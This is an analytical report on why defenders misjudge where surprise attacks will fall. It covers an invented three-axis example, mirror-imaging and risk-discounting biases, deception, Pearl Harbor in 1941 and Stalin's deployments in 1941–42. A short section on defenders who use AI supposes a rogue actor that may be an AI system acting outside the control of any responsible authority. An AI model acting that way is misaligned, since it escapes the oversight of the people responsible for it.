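# Why defenders misjudge the direction of surprise attacks

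## What it means to misjudge where an attack will come

A surprise attack finds its victim unprepared, either because the victim expected no attack or because it expected a different one. Political scientists and historians began to study such attacks in earnest during the Cold War, when governments feared a sudden nuclear strike, and they soon noticed that victims usually had some warning. Some of the best-known victims expected a war and had prepared their forces for it, but in the wrong place. One explanation is that defenders make the same errors in reasoning about their opponents from war to war. The other is that attackers choose where to strike, often after seeing where the defenders are, so even a defender who reasons well will sometimes guard the wrong place.

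Scholars call the general phenomenon strategic surprise. Arnold's *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* quotes the American political scientist Richard Betts, who defined it as the victim's failure to appreciate "whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike". Arnold extends the term to revolutions and financial crises. Others, such as the Israeli scholar Azar Gat, use it more narrowly. In *Strategic Surprise*, a 2025 exchange from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, Gat reserves the term for surprise at the very beginning of a war and treats later surprises as operational or tactical. This distinction matters little for the question of direction, because a general has the same problem of where to put his troops on the eve of a war and in its third year. In this report, strategic surprise means an attack whose occurrence, time, place or method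 the victim did not expect and had not prepared for.

### Five questions for a defender

Besides the four questions on Betts's list, a defender faces a fifth, which is how strong the attack will be. A defender can answer some of the five correctly and still lose badly by getting the others wrong. *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* (Cancian, 2018) sorts the classic cases roughly by which questions the defender got wrong. Before Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Americans expected a war but misjudged where it would begin. That same year, the Soviet leadership expected a German attack eventually but misjudged when it would come. For China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, Cancian adds a question of motive, since the Americans could see that China was able to intervene but not why it would.

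The date of an attack is hard to predict because even the attacker may not know it. According to *Strategic Warning*, a paper on the CIA's website, about 44 per cent of 162 operations with a set date started late and about five per cent started early. A spy who steals the correct date may therefore turn out to be wrong, and the false alarm can damage a commander's credibility. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely than it did in October, when the attack came. According to a note in Betts (1978), *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost so much credibility over the May alarm that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers.

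An axis, or direction, is the route or sector along which an attacker moves. An attacker often uses several axes at once and concentrates most of its force on one of them, which soldiers call the main effort. A defender misjudges the direction of an attack when it is wrong about which axis is the main effort. A defender that sees troops approaching on three roads but sends its reserves to the wrong one has made the same mistake as a defender that never noticed the right road.

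Suppose a country has twelve brigades of a few thousand soldiers each, and a border with three ways in. A broad valley in the north carries a motorway to the capital, a coastal plain in the south leads to a port, and the wooded hills between them have two poor roads. The country's intelligence service correctly predicts that its neighbour will attack, and on what date. The general staff puts eight brigades in the valley, three on the coast and one in the hills. The neighbour attacks with nine brigades, sending two to the valley, one to the coast and six to the hills. The defenders have the larger army and knew the date, but they misjudged where the main attack would come, so their one brigade in the hills faces six.

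### Why direction matters

Direction matters because no army is large enough to be strong everywhere, and an attacker does not need to be. Wirtz's lecture *Theory of Surprise* quotes the strategist Michael Handel's point that surprise lets the side with fewer troops gather superior force at a time and place it chooses. If the invented staff had spread its brigades evenly, four to each approach, the attacker's six in the hills would have met four. If it had guessed right and put eight there, the six would probably have failed. A guess is therefore worth making, but a wrong one leaves the defender worse off than spreading its forces evenly.

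A staff can hedge by holding some brigades back until the attacker commits itself. This works only if the reserve reaches the hills before the attacker gets through them, and surprise shortens the time available. Wirtz describes a successful surprise as temporarily removing the opponent from the battlefield. With no blown bridges or prepared artillery to slow it down, the attacker can work out when it will arrive from the speed of its vehicles. Errors about place are also harder to repair than errors about time. Minefields, bunkers and ammunition stores built on the wrong axis stay where they are, whereas troops who were ready a week early can wait another week, although Gat is right that no country can stay on full alert forever.

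Warning is information or analysis that gives a defender advance notice of a likely attack. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguishes strategic warning, which concerns the emergence of a serious threat, from tactical warning, which concerns the timing, method, perpetrator and target of a particular attack. Direction falls mostly under tactical warning, and a government can have plenty of strategic warning but almost no tactical warning. Ikani also objects to classifying warnings as successes or failures. A warning can go wrong in the analysis, on its way up the organisation, or in the minds of its recipients, and it can go partly right at each stage.

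The fighting on the Golan Heights in 1973 supports her argument. Israeli military intelligence judged that Syria was not heading for war, but it reported the Syrian build-up, and in response the army raised its force on the Heights from 77 tanks to 177. Gat argues that without the extra tanks and a last-minute warning from an Egyptian agent, Syria would have taken the Heights. Defenders can also be warned and still be unprepared. Arnold recalls that American forces in the Philippines had nine hours' notice after Pearl Harbor, yet the Japanese pilots found their aircraft parked wingtip to wingtip.

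### What the literature established

Four works set the terms of the debate:

- Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) introduced the distinction between signals, the pieces of evidence that point to what an enemy will do, and noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around them.
- Betts's article of 1978 argued that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent such failures, because many of their causes are dilemmas with no solution.
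- Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, turned from the lack of warning to the lack of response, since leaders from Stalin onwards had signs of attack in abundance and failed to act on them.
- Ephraim Kam's *Surprise Attack: The Victim's Perspective* (1988) followed the error from the judgement of the single analyst up through groups, agencies and political leaders.

Gat has since made a more pessimistic case. He counts about a dozen attempts in the twentieth century to open a war by surprise, all of which succeeded, whatever the victim's intelligence services were like. But this count may overstate how often surprise succeeds, because it would leave out attacks that were cancelled after a successful warning. Betts's 1978 article cites Avi Shlaim, a historian of the 1973 war, who pointed out that if analysts predict an attack and the attacker cancels because it has lost surprise, the prediction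 looks false. Gat also doesn't separate victims who misjudged the place from those who misjudged the date.

### Three biases

Three habits of thought could lead a defender to expect an attack along the wrong axis even when the evidence for the right one is available. Any of the three could lead the invented staff to put the same eight brigades in the valley.

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that an opponent weighs goals, costs and risks as the analyst would. Suppose the officers on the staff believe that wars end when governments fall. They would attack the capital themselves, so they guard the motorway leading to it. But the neighbour's ruler has no interest in the capital. He wants to capture a ruined monastery in the hills that his people regard as the birthplace of their nation. Arnold gives a real example from 1973. Israeli and American analysts correctly saw that Egypt and Syria could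 not win back their lost territory by force, and concluded that they would not try. But according to Henry Kissinger, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, meant to shake the belief that Israel was invincible. The analysts were wrong about whether an attack would come, but misunderstanding what an enemy wants can also lead defenders to expect an attack in the wrong place.

The rational-axis assumption is the belief that the attacker will take the approach that looks best on military or economic grounds. Suppose the neighbour does want the capital and the staff knows it. The staff compares the three approaches for distance, road capacity and room for tanks. The valley is best on all three, so the staff forecasts an attack there. But the comparison leaves out the staff's own eight brigades. Once they are in the valley, it is no longer the best way to the capital, and the neighbour will have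 made the same comparison and worked out where they are likely to be.

The assumption also fails when the attacker makes a mistake. Wirtz notes that before the Tet offensive of 1968, most American analysts dismissed reports that the Vietnamese communists were planning to set off a popular uprising in the South, because they judged that the southerners would not rise. The analysts were right about the southerners, but the communists launched the offensive anyway.

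Discounting of risky approaches means treating an approach as unlikely because it would be dangerous for the attacker or cause it heavy losses. This time the staff agrees that a quick thrust through the hills would bring the neighbour out behind the eight brigades. It still leaves only one brigade in the hills, because a column stuck on two poor roads would be an easy target and the neighbour might lose a third of its army in a day. According to Wirtz, the CIA judged in a September 1962 estimate that placing missiles in Cuba was too great a risk for the Soviet Union, and predicted that it would not do so.

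Handel saw that the reasoning undermines itself, because "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems", and so the smaller the risk becomes. In Wirtz's account, the weaker side has more reason to gamble on surprise because it cannot win a straightforward contest. The stronger side judges the gamble by how it would go against an alert opponent, finds it absurd, and does not prepare for it, which removes much of the danger that made the plan look absurd. An analyst who does spot the attacker's preparations has the thankless job of persuading superiors that the enemy is about to do something foolish. The economist Thomas Schelling, in a passage that appears in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), suspected that planners also make a simpler mistake, confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable.

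The eight brigades are in the valley in all three stories, so a map of the defences does not show which bias was at work. The biases differ in what would have led the staff to move the brigades. If the staff would have moved them on learning about the monastery, its error was mirror-imaging, because it had the enemy's values wrong. If it would have moved them after comparing the routes again with its own troops drawn in, it had misjudged the merits of each route. If it had the aim and the routes right, and would have moved them only on proof that the neighbour was willing to lose a third of its army, it was discounting risk. In real cases, the evidence therefore has to come from what commanders and analysts wrote and said at the time, and these records often show a mix of all three biases.

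These biases mix because a staff that lacks solid information about an opponent tends to fall back on the military thinking it knows best, its own. Wirtz treats this tendency as central to the problem. Officers who imagine the enemy as a version of themselves will assume all at once that he shares their aims, their ranking of the roads and their dislike of heavy losses. The biases can also occur separately. A staff may discount an attack through the hills because this particular neighbour has been cautious in every previous war, which involves no mirror-imaging.

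The first guess then shapes the evidence that follows. A staff that expects the attack in the valley sends its patrols and aircraft there, and they find activity. Arnold cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's more general point that people fit new information to what they already believe. When the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, about four years earlier than the United States had estimated, President Truman's defence secretary and his national security adviser at first refused to believe it, and the adviser hoped that a reactor had blown up.

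A defender can misplace a brigade without being biased. The staff has to put its troops somewhere, and a sensible allocation can turn out wrong because the attacker happens to go elsewhere. Defenders can also have good reason to discount a risky plan, since such plans are often as bad as they look. Khrushchev's own advisers warned him that the American reaction would wipe out any gain from the missiles in Cuba.

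### Deception

Deception is an effort by one side to give the other a false picture of what it intends or is able to do. It can work by suggesting so many possible targets that the defender spreads its forces thin, or by making the defender certain of the wrong one. The Allies did both before the Normandy landings of 1944, first suggesting landings in places as far apart as Norway and the Balkans, and then encouraging the German command to settle on the Pas-de-Calais.

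These biases make deception easier. Wirtz notes that an attacker can readily hide preparations from people who are not looking for them, and can mislead people by sending them evidence for what they already think. In the invented war, a few dozen dummy tanks at the mouth of the valley would have been worth their cost. Wirtz also quotes a specialist's claim that deception "never" backfires, which is hard to reconcile with his own remark that diversions can draw resources away from the main battle. The neighbour's two brigades in the valley, for example, did not fight in the hills.

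### Defenders who use AI

Some defenders' analysts or planners now rely on AI systems to interpret evidence or forecast what an opponent will do. The opponent may be a rogue actor, meaning a person, group or AI system that acts outside the control of any responsible authority. Would these defenders make the same mistakes about where the rogue actor will strike?

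## Pearl Harbor, 1941: American planners expected the blow in Southeast Asia

On the morning of 7 December 1941, 353 aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, and nearby airfields. They sank or badly damaged eight battleships and ten smaller vessels, and killed more than 2,300 servicemen. Few people in the US government doubted by then that war was close. Ten days earlier the Navy had sent its Pacific commanders a message that opened "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning". But the likely targets it listed were all thousands of miles west of Hawaii.

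### What Washington and Hawaii expected

In the first half of 1941 the United States planned to stay on the defensive in the Pacific, behind a line from Alaska through Hawaii to Panama. In July, American officials learned from decoded Japanese messages that Japan had decided to push further south, towards the European colonies of Southeast Asia. They responded with economic sanctions and a decision to defend the Philippines, then an American possession. The War Department planned to station large numbers of B-17 heavy bombers there, and to turn Midway and Wake, two small islands west of Hawaii, into staging posts for them, according to *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, a chapter of the US Army's official history on the online archive ibiblio.

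The planners knew that none of this would work before early 1942, but hardly anyone considered what to do if Japan moved first. Hawaii had become a depot on the route to Manila. At the beginning of November, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, feared he would not finish reinforcing the Philippines in time, according to the Marshall Foundation's *So Little Time* (2014), a chapter of his biography.

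On 24 November Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, warned their commanders of a surprise move "in any direction", including an attack on the Philippines or Guam. Three days later Stark's staff sent a narrower message, the war warning. They expected Japan to land troops within days in the Philippines, in Thailand, on the Kra Peninsula (the neck of land joining Thailand to Malaya) or possibly in Borneo. The message went to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from Pearl Harbor, and to the fleet in the Philippines.

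*The War Warning of November 27th*, part of the Hewitt Inquiry, a Navy investigation of the attack, records how the officers behind the message later explained leaving Hawaii out. Stark had named the places where the best intelligence suggested the Japanese would attack, and he and his advisers generally did not expect a raid on Hawaii. His deputy, Royal Ingersoll, pointed out that the Japanese landing craft could only have been meant for the Far East. Richmond Kelly Turner, the chief war planner, testified that he had expected some kind of attack on Hawaii, but not a landing, and had therefore listed only the places that Japan would want to seize. He testified after the attack, when any officer would have wanted to remember foreseeing it, and the message itself did not tell Kimmel that Turner expected an attack on Hawaii.

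Turner also explained that the first message was a deduction and so covered any kind of move, whereas by the 27th the staff knew that the Japanese were sailing. This better information made the second warning more precise but less useful to Hawaii.

The forecast was right about Southeast Asia. Japan attacked the Philippines and Malaya on the first day of the war and landed in Borneo about a week later. Measured by troops and transports, the main effort went where Stark's staff had expected. They were wrong about the carriers, which Japan sent to Pearl Harbor to keep the Pacific Fleet from interfering with the southern offensive. This was a narrower error than misjudging the direction of the main attack, but that did not lessen the losses at Pearl Harbor.

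### The evidence that pointed to Hawaii

American officers had practised attacking Pearl Harbor for years before 1941. On 7 February 1932, a Sunday like the day of the Japanese attack, Admiral Harry Yarnell launched 152 planes before dawn from the carriers *Saratoga* and *Lexington* during a joint Army and Navy exercise. According to American Heritage's *Early Warning*, his pilots simulated strafing planes parked on the runways and dropped twenty tons of imaginary bombs on airfields, ships and Army headquarters, and no fighters took off to meet them. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, the umpires charged the attackers with heavy losses and played down the damage ashore. In a 1938 exercise the *Saratoga* again showed that a carrier could launch such a surprise attack, and the Army's historians think this may have suggested to the Japanese that one was feasible.

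*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) cites a December 1940 memo in which Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, the naval district commander in Hawaii, warned that Japan's first blow against the United States would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor. Copple adds that war games at the Naval War College and in Washington opened with a carrier attack on the base. In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo reported a rumour that Japan was planning such an attack.

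The exercises of 1932 and 1938 show that the American services had imagined an attack on Pearl Harbor in some detail, but by 1941 their officers had stopped expecting one. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, an essay arguing that AI will not end intelligence surprises, says that high-ranking officers refused in 1941 to run a wargame of such an attack because they thought it too improbable. He offers this as an example of a lack of imagination, which doesn't fit the earlier exercises. He names neither the officers nor the game, though someone may well have turned down such a proposal that year.

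On 31 March 1941, Major General Frederick Martin, who commanded the Army's air force in Hawaii, and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who commanded the Navy's patrol planes there, signed a *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action*. They noted that Japan had never declared war before attacking. They judged an air attack to be the "most likely and dangerous" threat to Oahu, and thought it would probably come from carriers that had approached to within 300 miles. They thought a dawn attack had a high chance of achieving complete surprise, and that the defending fighters might be slow to take off. In December the Japanese launched their planes early in the morning from about 200 miles away.

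Martin and Bellinger wrote that a successful raid on Pearl Harbor might prevent American forces from taking the offensive in the western Pacific for a long time. Anyone who expected Japan to attack Southeast Asia therefore also had reason to expect a raid on Pearl Harbor, since Japan had a motive for it.

However, the estimate openly acknowledged a weakness. Guarding against a dawn raid would have required daily patrols in all directions, and the officers had enough aircraft and crews to do that only for a very short period. They therefore ruled out daily patrols unless other intelligence showed that a raid was probable "within rather narrow time limits". The officers who understood the danger best thus relied on others to warn them when to take their main precaution.

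Some of that intelligence may have reached Washington in the autumn. On 24 September the Japanese foreign minister, Toyoda (1941), asked the consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. He particularly wanted to know about ships tied up at wharves and buoys, and whether two or more shared a wharf. American codebreakers intercepted the request and had translated it by 9 October. The consulate had been reporting on the fleet for months. In February, Okuda (1941) reported from Honolulu that six battleships, 35 destroyers and 36 submarines were in port. Counts like this show whether the fleet is in port, but the ships' berths are more useful to a bomber pilot.

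### Why the commanders discounted the danger

Most commanders assumed that an attack on Hawaii would not serve Japan's purposes. Japan wanted territory in the south, its troops were moving south, and nobody thought it could land an army on Oahu. A planner who pictured the attack as an invasion had good reason to leave Hawaii off the list of likely targets. The war warning followed this reasoning and did not consider the raid Martin and Bellinger had in mind, which was meant to protect an invasion somewhere else.

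Many officials also thought Japan was too weak to take on the United States. About 28 November the Army's intelligence staff judged Japan "completely extended militarily and economically", and on 5 December they predicted that only Germany would be able to launch large offensives in the next four months. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, believed that no Japanese carrier plane could catch one of his new bombers. On 3 December the *Honolulu Advertiser* told its readers that Japan had a navy "but no air arm to support it". Japan then had ten aircraft carriers, while the United States and its associates had three in the Pacific. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article from the CIA's archives, Northridge attributes such estimates to national stereotypes and wishful thinking.

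The belief that a weaker country will not attack a stronger one is a reason to doubt any war between them, including one that starts in Manila. Roosevelt wondered as late as 21 November whether Japan was bluffing. By the 27th his military chiefs regarded war as all but certain, yet they still thought Hawaii safe. Schelling pointed out the inconsistency in passages that SKMurphy reproduces. He wrote that a raid on Pearl Harbor was a long shot for Japan, but so was the whole war, and once Japan had accepted the larger gamble the smaller one "hardly appears reckless".

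Kimmel's staff gave most weight to the risk to the Japanese carriers. On the morning of 27 November, before the war warning arrived, Kimmel asked his war plans officer, Captain Charles McMorris, what the chances were of a surprise raid on Oahu. McMorris answered "none". Nobody in the room disagreed, including Lieutenant General Walter Short, who commanded the Army's forces in Hawaii and relied on the Navy to warn him of an attack from the sea. According to the Army history on ibiblio, the officers assumed that Japan would not risk its carriers while most of the Pacific Fleet was in or west of Hawaiian waters. Short's intelligence staff also called the probability of a carrier attack "negligible" because the fleet was there. But as Schelling put it, "a fine deterrent can make a superb target", and the fleet was what the Japanese wanted to hit.

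The Japanese naval staff largely shared the American planners' assessment of the risk. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, first proposed the attack in January 1941, and the staff opposed it for months as too dangerous. After a tabletop war game in September, Japanese officers concluded that they might lose two carriers and a third of the planes. The staff did not formally approve the attack until 20 October. The Americans judged the odds roughly correctly but did not expect Yamamoto to accept them. He lost 29 planes in combat and no carriers, partly because the defenders had not prepared for an attack they thought too dangerous to attempt, an example of the paradox of risk that Handel described.

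Histories of the attack usually add a technical reason. Torpedoes dropped from aircraft plunge deep before levelling out, and Pearl Harbor is only about forty feet deep, so American naval officers expected them to bury themselves in the mud. The Japanese had the same problem and solved it only in early October, by fitting wooden fins. The belief helps explain why the battleships were so exposed, since torpedo planes did the worst of the damage to the ships, but it is a poor explanation for expecting no raid at all. Dive bombers and high-level bombers did not need deep water, and almost half the American dead were killed when a single converted naval shell, dropped as a bomb, blew up the battleship *Arizona*.

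Sabotage was the danger that Short and Marshall took seriously. Marshall said afterwards that he had "fully anticipated a terrific effort to cripple everything out there by sabotage". Short's intelligence staff noted that no resident of Hawaii had done anything to suggest sabotage. On 27 November Short received a warning that the War Department had written for the commander in the Philippines and lightly adapted for him. It described Japanese action as unpredictable and instructed him to carry out reconnaissance and not to alarm civilians. Within half an hour he replied that he had alerted his command "to prevent sabotage", the lowest of three levels of alert.

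The next day Washington sent two more messages about sabotage. Short thought they were replies to his report, and when nobody objected to his measures, he concluded that the War Department approved. He and his superiors had each mistaken the other's silence for agreement. His measures also made an air raid more destructive. His airmen kept their planes in close rows so that fewer guards could watch them, and the mobile anti-aircraft batteries had to fetch their ammunition from a depot during the attack. At Wheeler Field, the main fighter base, Japanese pilots destroyed or badly damaged more than two-thirds of the aircraft. As an exception to his routine, Short ordered the Army's new radar sets to operate from four to seven each morning, because earlier studies had identified those hours as the most likely time for a carrier strike.

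Some of the reasons had little to do with judging the Japanese. Short said that a higher alert would have made orderly training impossible. Kimmel had about fifty long-range patrol planes and chose to prepare them for the coming war because he thought partial searches would be ineffective. Washington meanwhile proposed sending fifty of Short's best fighters, about half of those he could use, from Hawaii to Midway and Wake. Kimmel took this as a sign that his superiors knew of no threat to Oahu. He persuaded them to send Marine planes instead, according to the U.S. Navy. The carriers *Enterprise* and *Lexington* left Pearl Harbor to deliver them, and neither was back by 7 December.

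Of the three biases, the discounting of risky approaches is the best documented, because officers wrote it down or said it aloud before the attack. The rational-axis assumption appears in the war warning's list of places worth invading. Mirror-imaging is harder to establish. American officers weighed the danger to the Japanese carriers as they would have for their own, but so did Yamamoto's colleagues, and an analyst with perfect insight into the Japanese naval staff in August would have reported that it opposed the plan.

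### Signals and noise

In her book, Wohlstetter tried to explain how a government with so much information could be so surprised. Her answer rests on the distinction between signals and noise. A signal is hard to hear against the noise, she later wrote, "in particular when you are listening for the wrong signal". Abundant information can make signals even harder to hear because it also brings in more noise.

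According to a CIA (1946) memorandum on the intercepts, which Americans called Magic, many of them concerned Japanese consuls spying on ships and military installations. A translator who had worked through them would have seen Toyoda's request about the berths as one more question about ships. Toyoda had also invited the consulate to abbreviate its replies as much as it liked, so the areas might have been a way of keeping the cables short. In November his successor, Togo (1941), asked Honolulu for another report. Codebreakers translated that request on 5 December, and the text lists "Manila Bay" among the places of interest. According to a note attached to the published version, this probably means Mamala Bay, just off Honolulu. "Manila Bay" would have looked natural to a reader already thinking about the Philippines.

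Expectations also affected how officers interpreted a lack of radio signals. On 27 November the Navy's radio analysts at Pearl Harbor reported, in ibiblio's *Communication Intelligence Summary, 27 November 1941* (1941), that Japan's carriers were "still located in home waters". The strike force was leaving the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, at about that time, and it kept radio silence. Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, was used to hearing carriers at sea, so he took the silence to mean that they were in port. Turner, in Washington, noticed a sudden drop in Japanese naval radio traffic in late November and correctly concluded that the fleet had sailed. But he was watching the South China Sea, where there was a lot of Japanese activity. On 2 December American forces reported, in a dispatch among the exhibits of the Joint Committee (1941), the congressional inquiry, that there were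 21 transports in Camranh Bay, on the coast of Indochina, and three submarines heading south.

More than four hours before the attack, the Navy sighted a midget submarine near the harbour entrance, and at 6:45 it sank one. Under standing orders, an unidentified submarine there counted as a warning of a larger attack, but officers were still checking the reports when the bombs fell, and nobody told the Army. Shortly after seven, a radar station operating past its scheduled hours picked up the first wave of planes 130 miles out. The lieutenant who took the call knew that American carriers were at sea and assumed the planes were theirs. Schelling called the underlying fault a "poverty of expectations", meaning an obsession with a few familiar dangers.

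One objection to this account is that it is clear only in hindsight. Historians know which messages were signals because they know where the bombs fell. Wohlstetter acknowledged this, comparing the historian to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then easily spots the clues. She also observed that in most accounts of Pearl Harbor, the noise had been forgotten while the signals stood out more and more clearly.

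The objection goes further than Wohlstetter took it, because much of what hid the attack on Hawaii wasn't noise in her sense of irrelevant or misleading information. The transports in Camranh Bay were true signs of attacks that Japan did make, in Southeast Asia. If Japan had called off the Hawaiian raid, as the strike force had orders to do if the negotiations succeeded, historians would now dismiss the berth request along with the other consular gossip. An analyst on 6 December therefore could not have sorted the reports into signals and noise. Wohlstetter's remarks on expectation would have helped him more. Without knowing the future, he could have asked what signs he would expect, such as radio silence from the carriers, if Japan were heading for Hawaii as well as Malaya.

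### Were the signals strong enough?

Copple calls the indications "ample warning" and argues that Kimmel and Short could have acted but kept waiting for certainty. Schelling also blamed the strategic analysis more than the warning. But in his 1944 testimony to the Army's investigating board, which ibiblio's *Critical Period* reproduces, Kimmel insisted that none of his intelligence gave him reason to expect an air attack on Pearl Harbor. Martin, who had helped predict such an attack in March, told the same board that on the information available he had seen no more danger of a surprise attack than Short had.

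Kimmel had a point, because the decoded Japanese messages did not go to him, according to ibiblio's *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, although some of the warnings he received drew on them. He therefore could not compare the berth request with Martin and Bellinger's estimate. Stronger evidence existed, but nobody in the United States had read it yet. The Naval History and Heritage Command describes a collection of Japanese naval messages, including one of 27 November from Imperial Headquarters to the strike force, that American codebreakers did not decrypt until Congress was investigating the attack.

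Scholars, like the witnesses, disagree about this. The Forge, an Australian military education site, contrasts an "orthodox" school with a "revisionist" one. It places Betts, Wirtz and Handel in the orthodox school, which holds that surprise is an inherent part of international life. The Israeli scholar Ariel Levite, the best-known dissenter from that view, compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, American codebreakers identified the target and the approximate date, and Kimmel's successor had his carriers waiting. Levite concluded that commanders do heed good intelligence, and that in December 1941 they had too little of it. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because after Pearl Harbor no American admiral would have told his chief that the chance of a Japanese raid was "none".

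The signals could not justify the daily search in every direction that Martin and Bellinger had described, because they did not narrow the date of an attack to the few days that crews could have kept up the search. Dispersing the fighters, putting ammunition beside the guns and telling the Army about a sunken submarine would have taken far less effort. The commanders could have justified these steps with the estimate of March 1941 and a war warning, whether or not they had seen the request about the berths.

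## The Soviet Union, 1941 and 1942: Stalin guarded the wrong sector twice

The American planners of 1941 correctly forecast where Japan would send most of its troops. Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, misjudged the direction of the main German attack in both 1941 and 1942. In 1941 he put his strongest forces in Ukraine, and the Germans made their heaviest attack further north, towards Moscow. In 1942 he gave priority to Moscow, and they attacked in the south. Historians have argued at length over why Stalin doubted in June 1941 that Germany would attack at all, but that question is separate from his errors about direction, because the deployment he had approved favoured Ukraine whatever the date of the attack.

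### The German main effort in 1941

The Pripyat Marshes, a wide belt of swamp and forest on what is now the border between Belarus and Ukraine, divided the Soviet western frontier in two. An invader going north of them could head through Minsk and Smolensk to Moscow, or along the Baltic coast to Leningrad. An invader going south could head for Kiev and the grain of Ukraine, and then for the coal and heavy industry of the Donets Basin.

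According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, the Soviet General Staff expected the main German drive north of the marshes. It thought the Germans would threaten the great cities there to make the Red Army stand and be destroyed, rather than save itself by retreating as the Russian army had in 1812. But Stalin believed that Germany needed resources for a long war, above all Ukrainian coal, iron ore and grain, and the oil of the Caucasus. In the autumn of 1940 he overruled the General Staff and insisted on placing more troops south of the marshes than north of them.

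Some German officers had also favoured the south. In July 1940 Franz Halder, the chief of staff of the German army, concluded that an attack from East Prussia and northern Poland towards Moscow had the best chance of success, but the first draft from his own operations staff put the main effort south of the marshes. Halder's preference prevailed, and Army Group Center, which was to advance through Minsk and Smolensk, received two of the four panzer groups. The panzer groups were armoured armies in all but name, according to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the war in the east.

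Most Soviet accounts put 170 divisions in the western border districts on 22 June 1941, the day of the invasion. The standard Russian breakdown places nearly half of them in Ukraine and along the Black Sea:

| Sector | Soviet divisions | German army groups |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad and the Finnish border | 21 | None (Finnish troops and a small German force) |
| Baltic coast | 25 | North: two armies, one panzer group |
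| Minsk, towards Moscow | 44 | Center: two armies, two panzer groups |
| Ukraine and the Black Sea | 80 | South: three armies, one panzer group |

The two panzer groups of Army Group Center met near Minsk in about a week and cut off most of the Soviet Western Front (a front was an army group). In Ukraine the Germans faced stronger forces and advanced more slowly. Late in the summer Hitler turned one of Army Group Center's panzer groups south to help encircle the Soviet armies around Kiev.

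Stalin had understood Hitler's wishes fairly well. Most German generals believed the Red Army would have to make its last stand in front of Moscow, while Hitler believed it would do so in Ukraine and the Caucasus. In March 1942 the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, recorded Hitler's claim that he had never meant to go to Moscow and had wanted to cut off the Caucasus instead. The claim was self-serving, since the attack on Moscow had failed by then and Hitler was blaming his generals, but he really was interested in the region's oil.

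Stalin misjudged how long Hitler expected to fight. A government preparing for a long war needs grain and coal early on. Hitler expected to defeat the Soviet Union in a single summer, so he had to destroy the Red Army quickly. Stalin therefore guarded the axis that made sense for the war he expected, an error that combines the rational-axis assumption with some mirror-imaging.

### A forecast, or a plan to strike back?

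Some historians doubt that the Soviet command weighted its forces toward Ukraine because it expected the main German attack there. The Soviet field regulations of 1936 taught that defence could not decide a war and that its purpose was to regain the initiative and prepare a counteroffensive. If the command meant to strike back from Ukraine into southern Poland, it had reason to put its tanks in Ukraine regardless of where it expected the Germans to attack.

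The best evidence for this reading is a draft plan of 15 May 1941. According to Military Review's *About "Zhukov's Plan" of May 15, 1941*, Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the General Staff, proposed to attack the German army while it was still deploying, before it could organise a front. The Southwestern Front in Ukraine would deliver the main blow, with help from part of the Western Front.

Zhukov's draft is limited evidence of why Stalin weighted his forces as he did, because Stalin had settled the weighting about seven months earlier and there is no good evidence that he approved the proposal. In the draft, Zhukov wanted to defeat the main forces of the German army, and he expected to find them south of Brest, preparing to strike towards Kiev. That was partly why an offensive from Ukraine appealed to him.

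The forecast and the offensive plan supported each other, so the map of June 1941 cannot show which mattered more. Proof that the Germans were massing in front of Minsk should have led Stalin to move divisions north if he cared only about the forecast, but he might have left them in Ukraine if he cared mainly about the counteroffensive, because from there they could strike the flank of an army heading for Moscow. 1941 is therefore a weaker example of the rational-axis assumption than the story of Stalin and the grain suggests. The records of what he and his generals believed in 1942 are clearer.

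### Why Stalin expected an attack on Moscow in 1942

The German advance on Moscow failed in December 1941. On 5 April 1942 Hitler signed Directive 41, the plan for a new summer campaign. His armies were to hold their positions in the centre, take Leningrad in the north, and break through to the Caucasus in the south in a series of operations code-named Blau ("blue"). Morozov's article on both sides' plans for Stalingrad, *Сталинград в стратегических замыслах военно-политического руководства СССР и Германии в 1942–1943 гг* (2023), quotes the post-war testimony of Friedrich Paulus, who commanded the German Sixth Army in that campaign. Paulus said Moscow had remained the most important direction militarily, but Germany lacked the economic base for a broad offensive there and first had to seize ore, oil and grain in the south.

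Soviet intelligence officers had worked out most of this before Hitler signed the directive. On 18 March the General Staff's intelligence section predicted that the Germans would make their main effort in the south, with a feint towards Moscow, and judged that they could no longer attack on a broad front. Five days later the security police, the NKVD, reported that the main blow would pass through Rostov towards Stalingrad and the North Caucasus. But it also expected major operations against Moscow and Leningrad, because the German command saw taking them as a matter of prestige. Morozov observes that this left the high command to decide which attack would be the main one.

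Stalin and the General Staff expected two attacks and thought the one on Moscow would be the larger. According to Morozov, who cites Russian military archives, their main reason was that more than seventy German divisions, the biggest concentration on the front, stood opposite Moscow. The General Staff thought a drive to the Caucasus was possible, and that it would cut off the oil and the Allied supplies coming through Iran, but that it could only be secondary because it would leave most of the Red Army untouched. Alexander Vasilevskiy, who became chief of the General Staff that summer, later wrote that most of the front commanders had shared this view.

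The seventy divisions were far below full strength. On 1 May Army Group Centre had only 35 per cent of its original infantry strength, and the German army staff judged that it could mount large operations only along the railways. According to Morozov, a shortage of recruits forced the Germans to cut 69 infantry divisions in the centre and north from three regiments to two. The replacements, the new tanks and the rested divisions were going to Army Group South.

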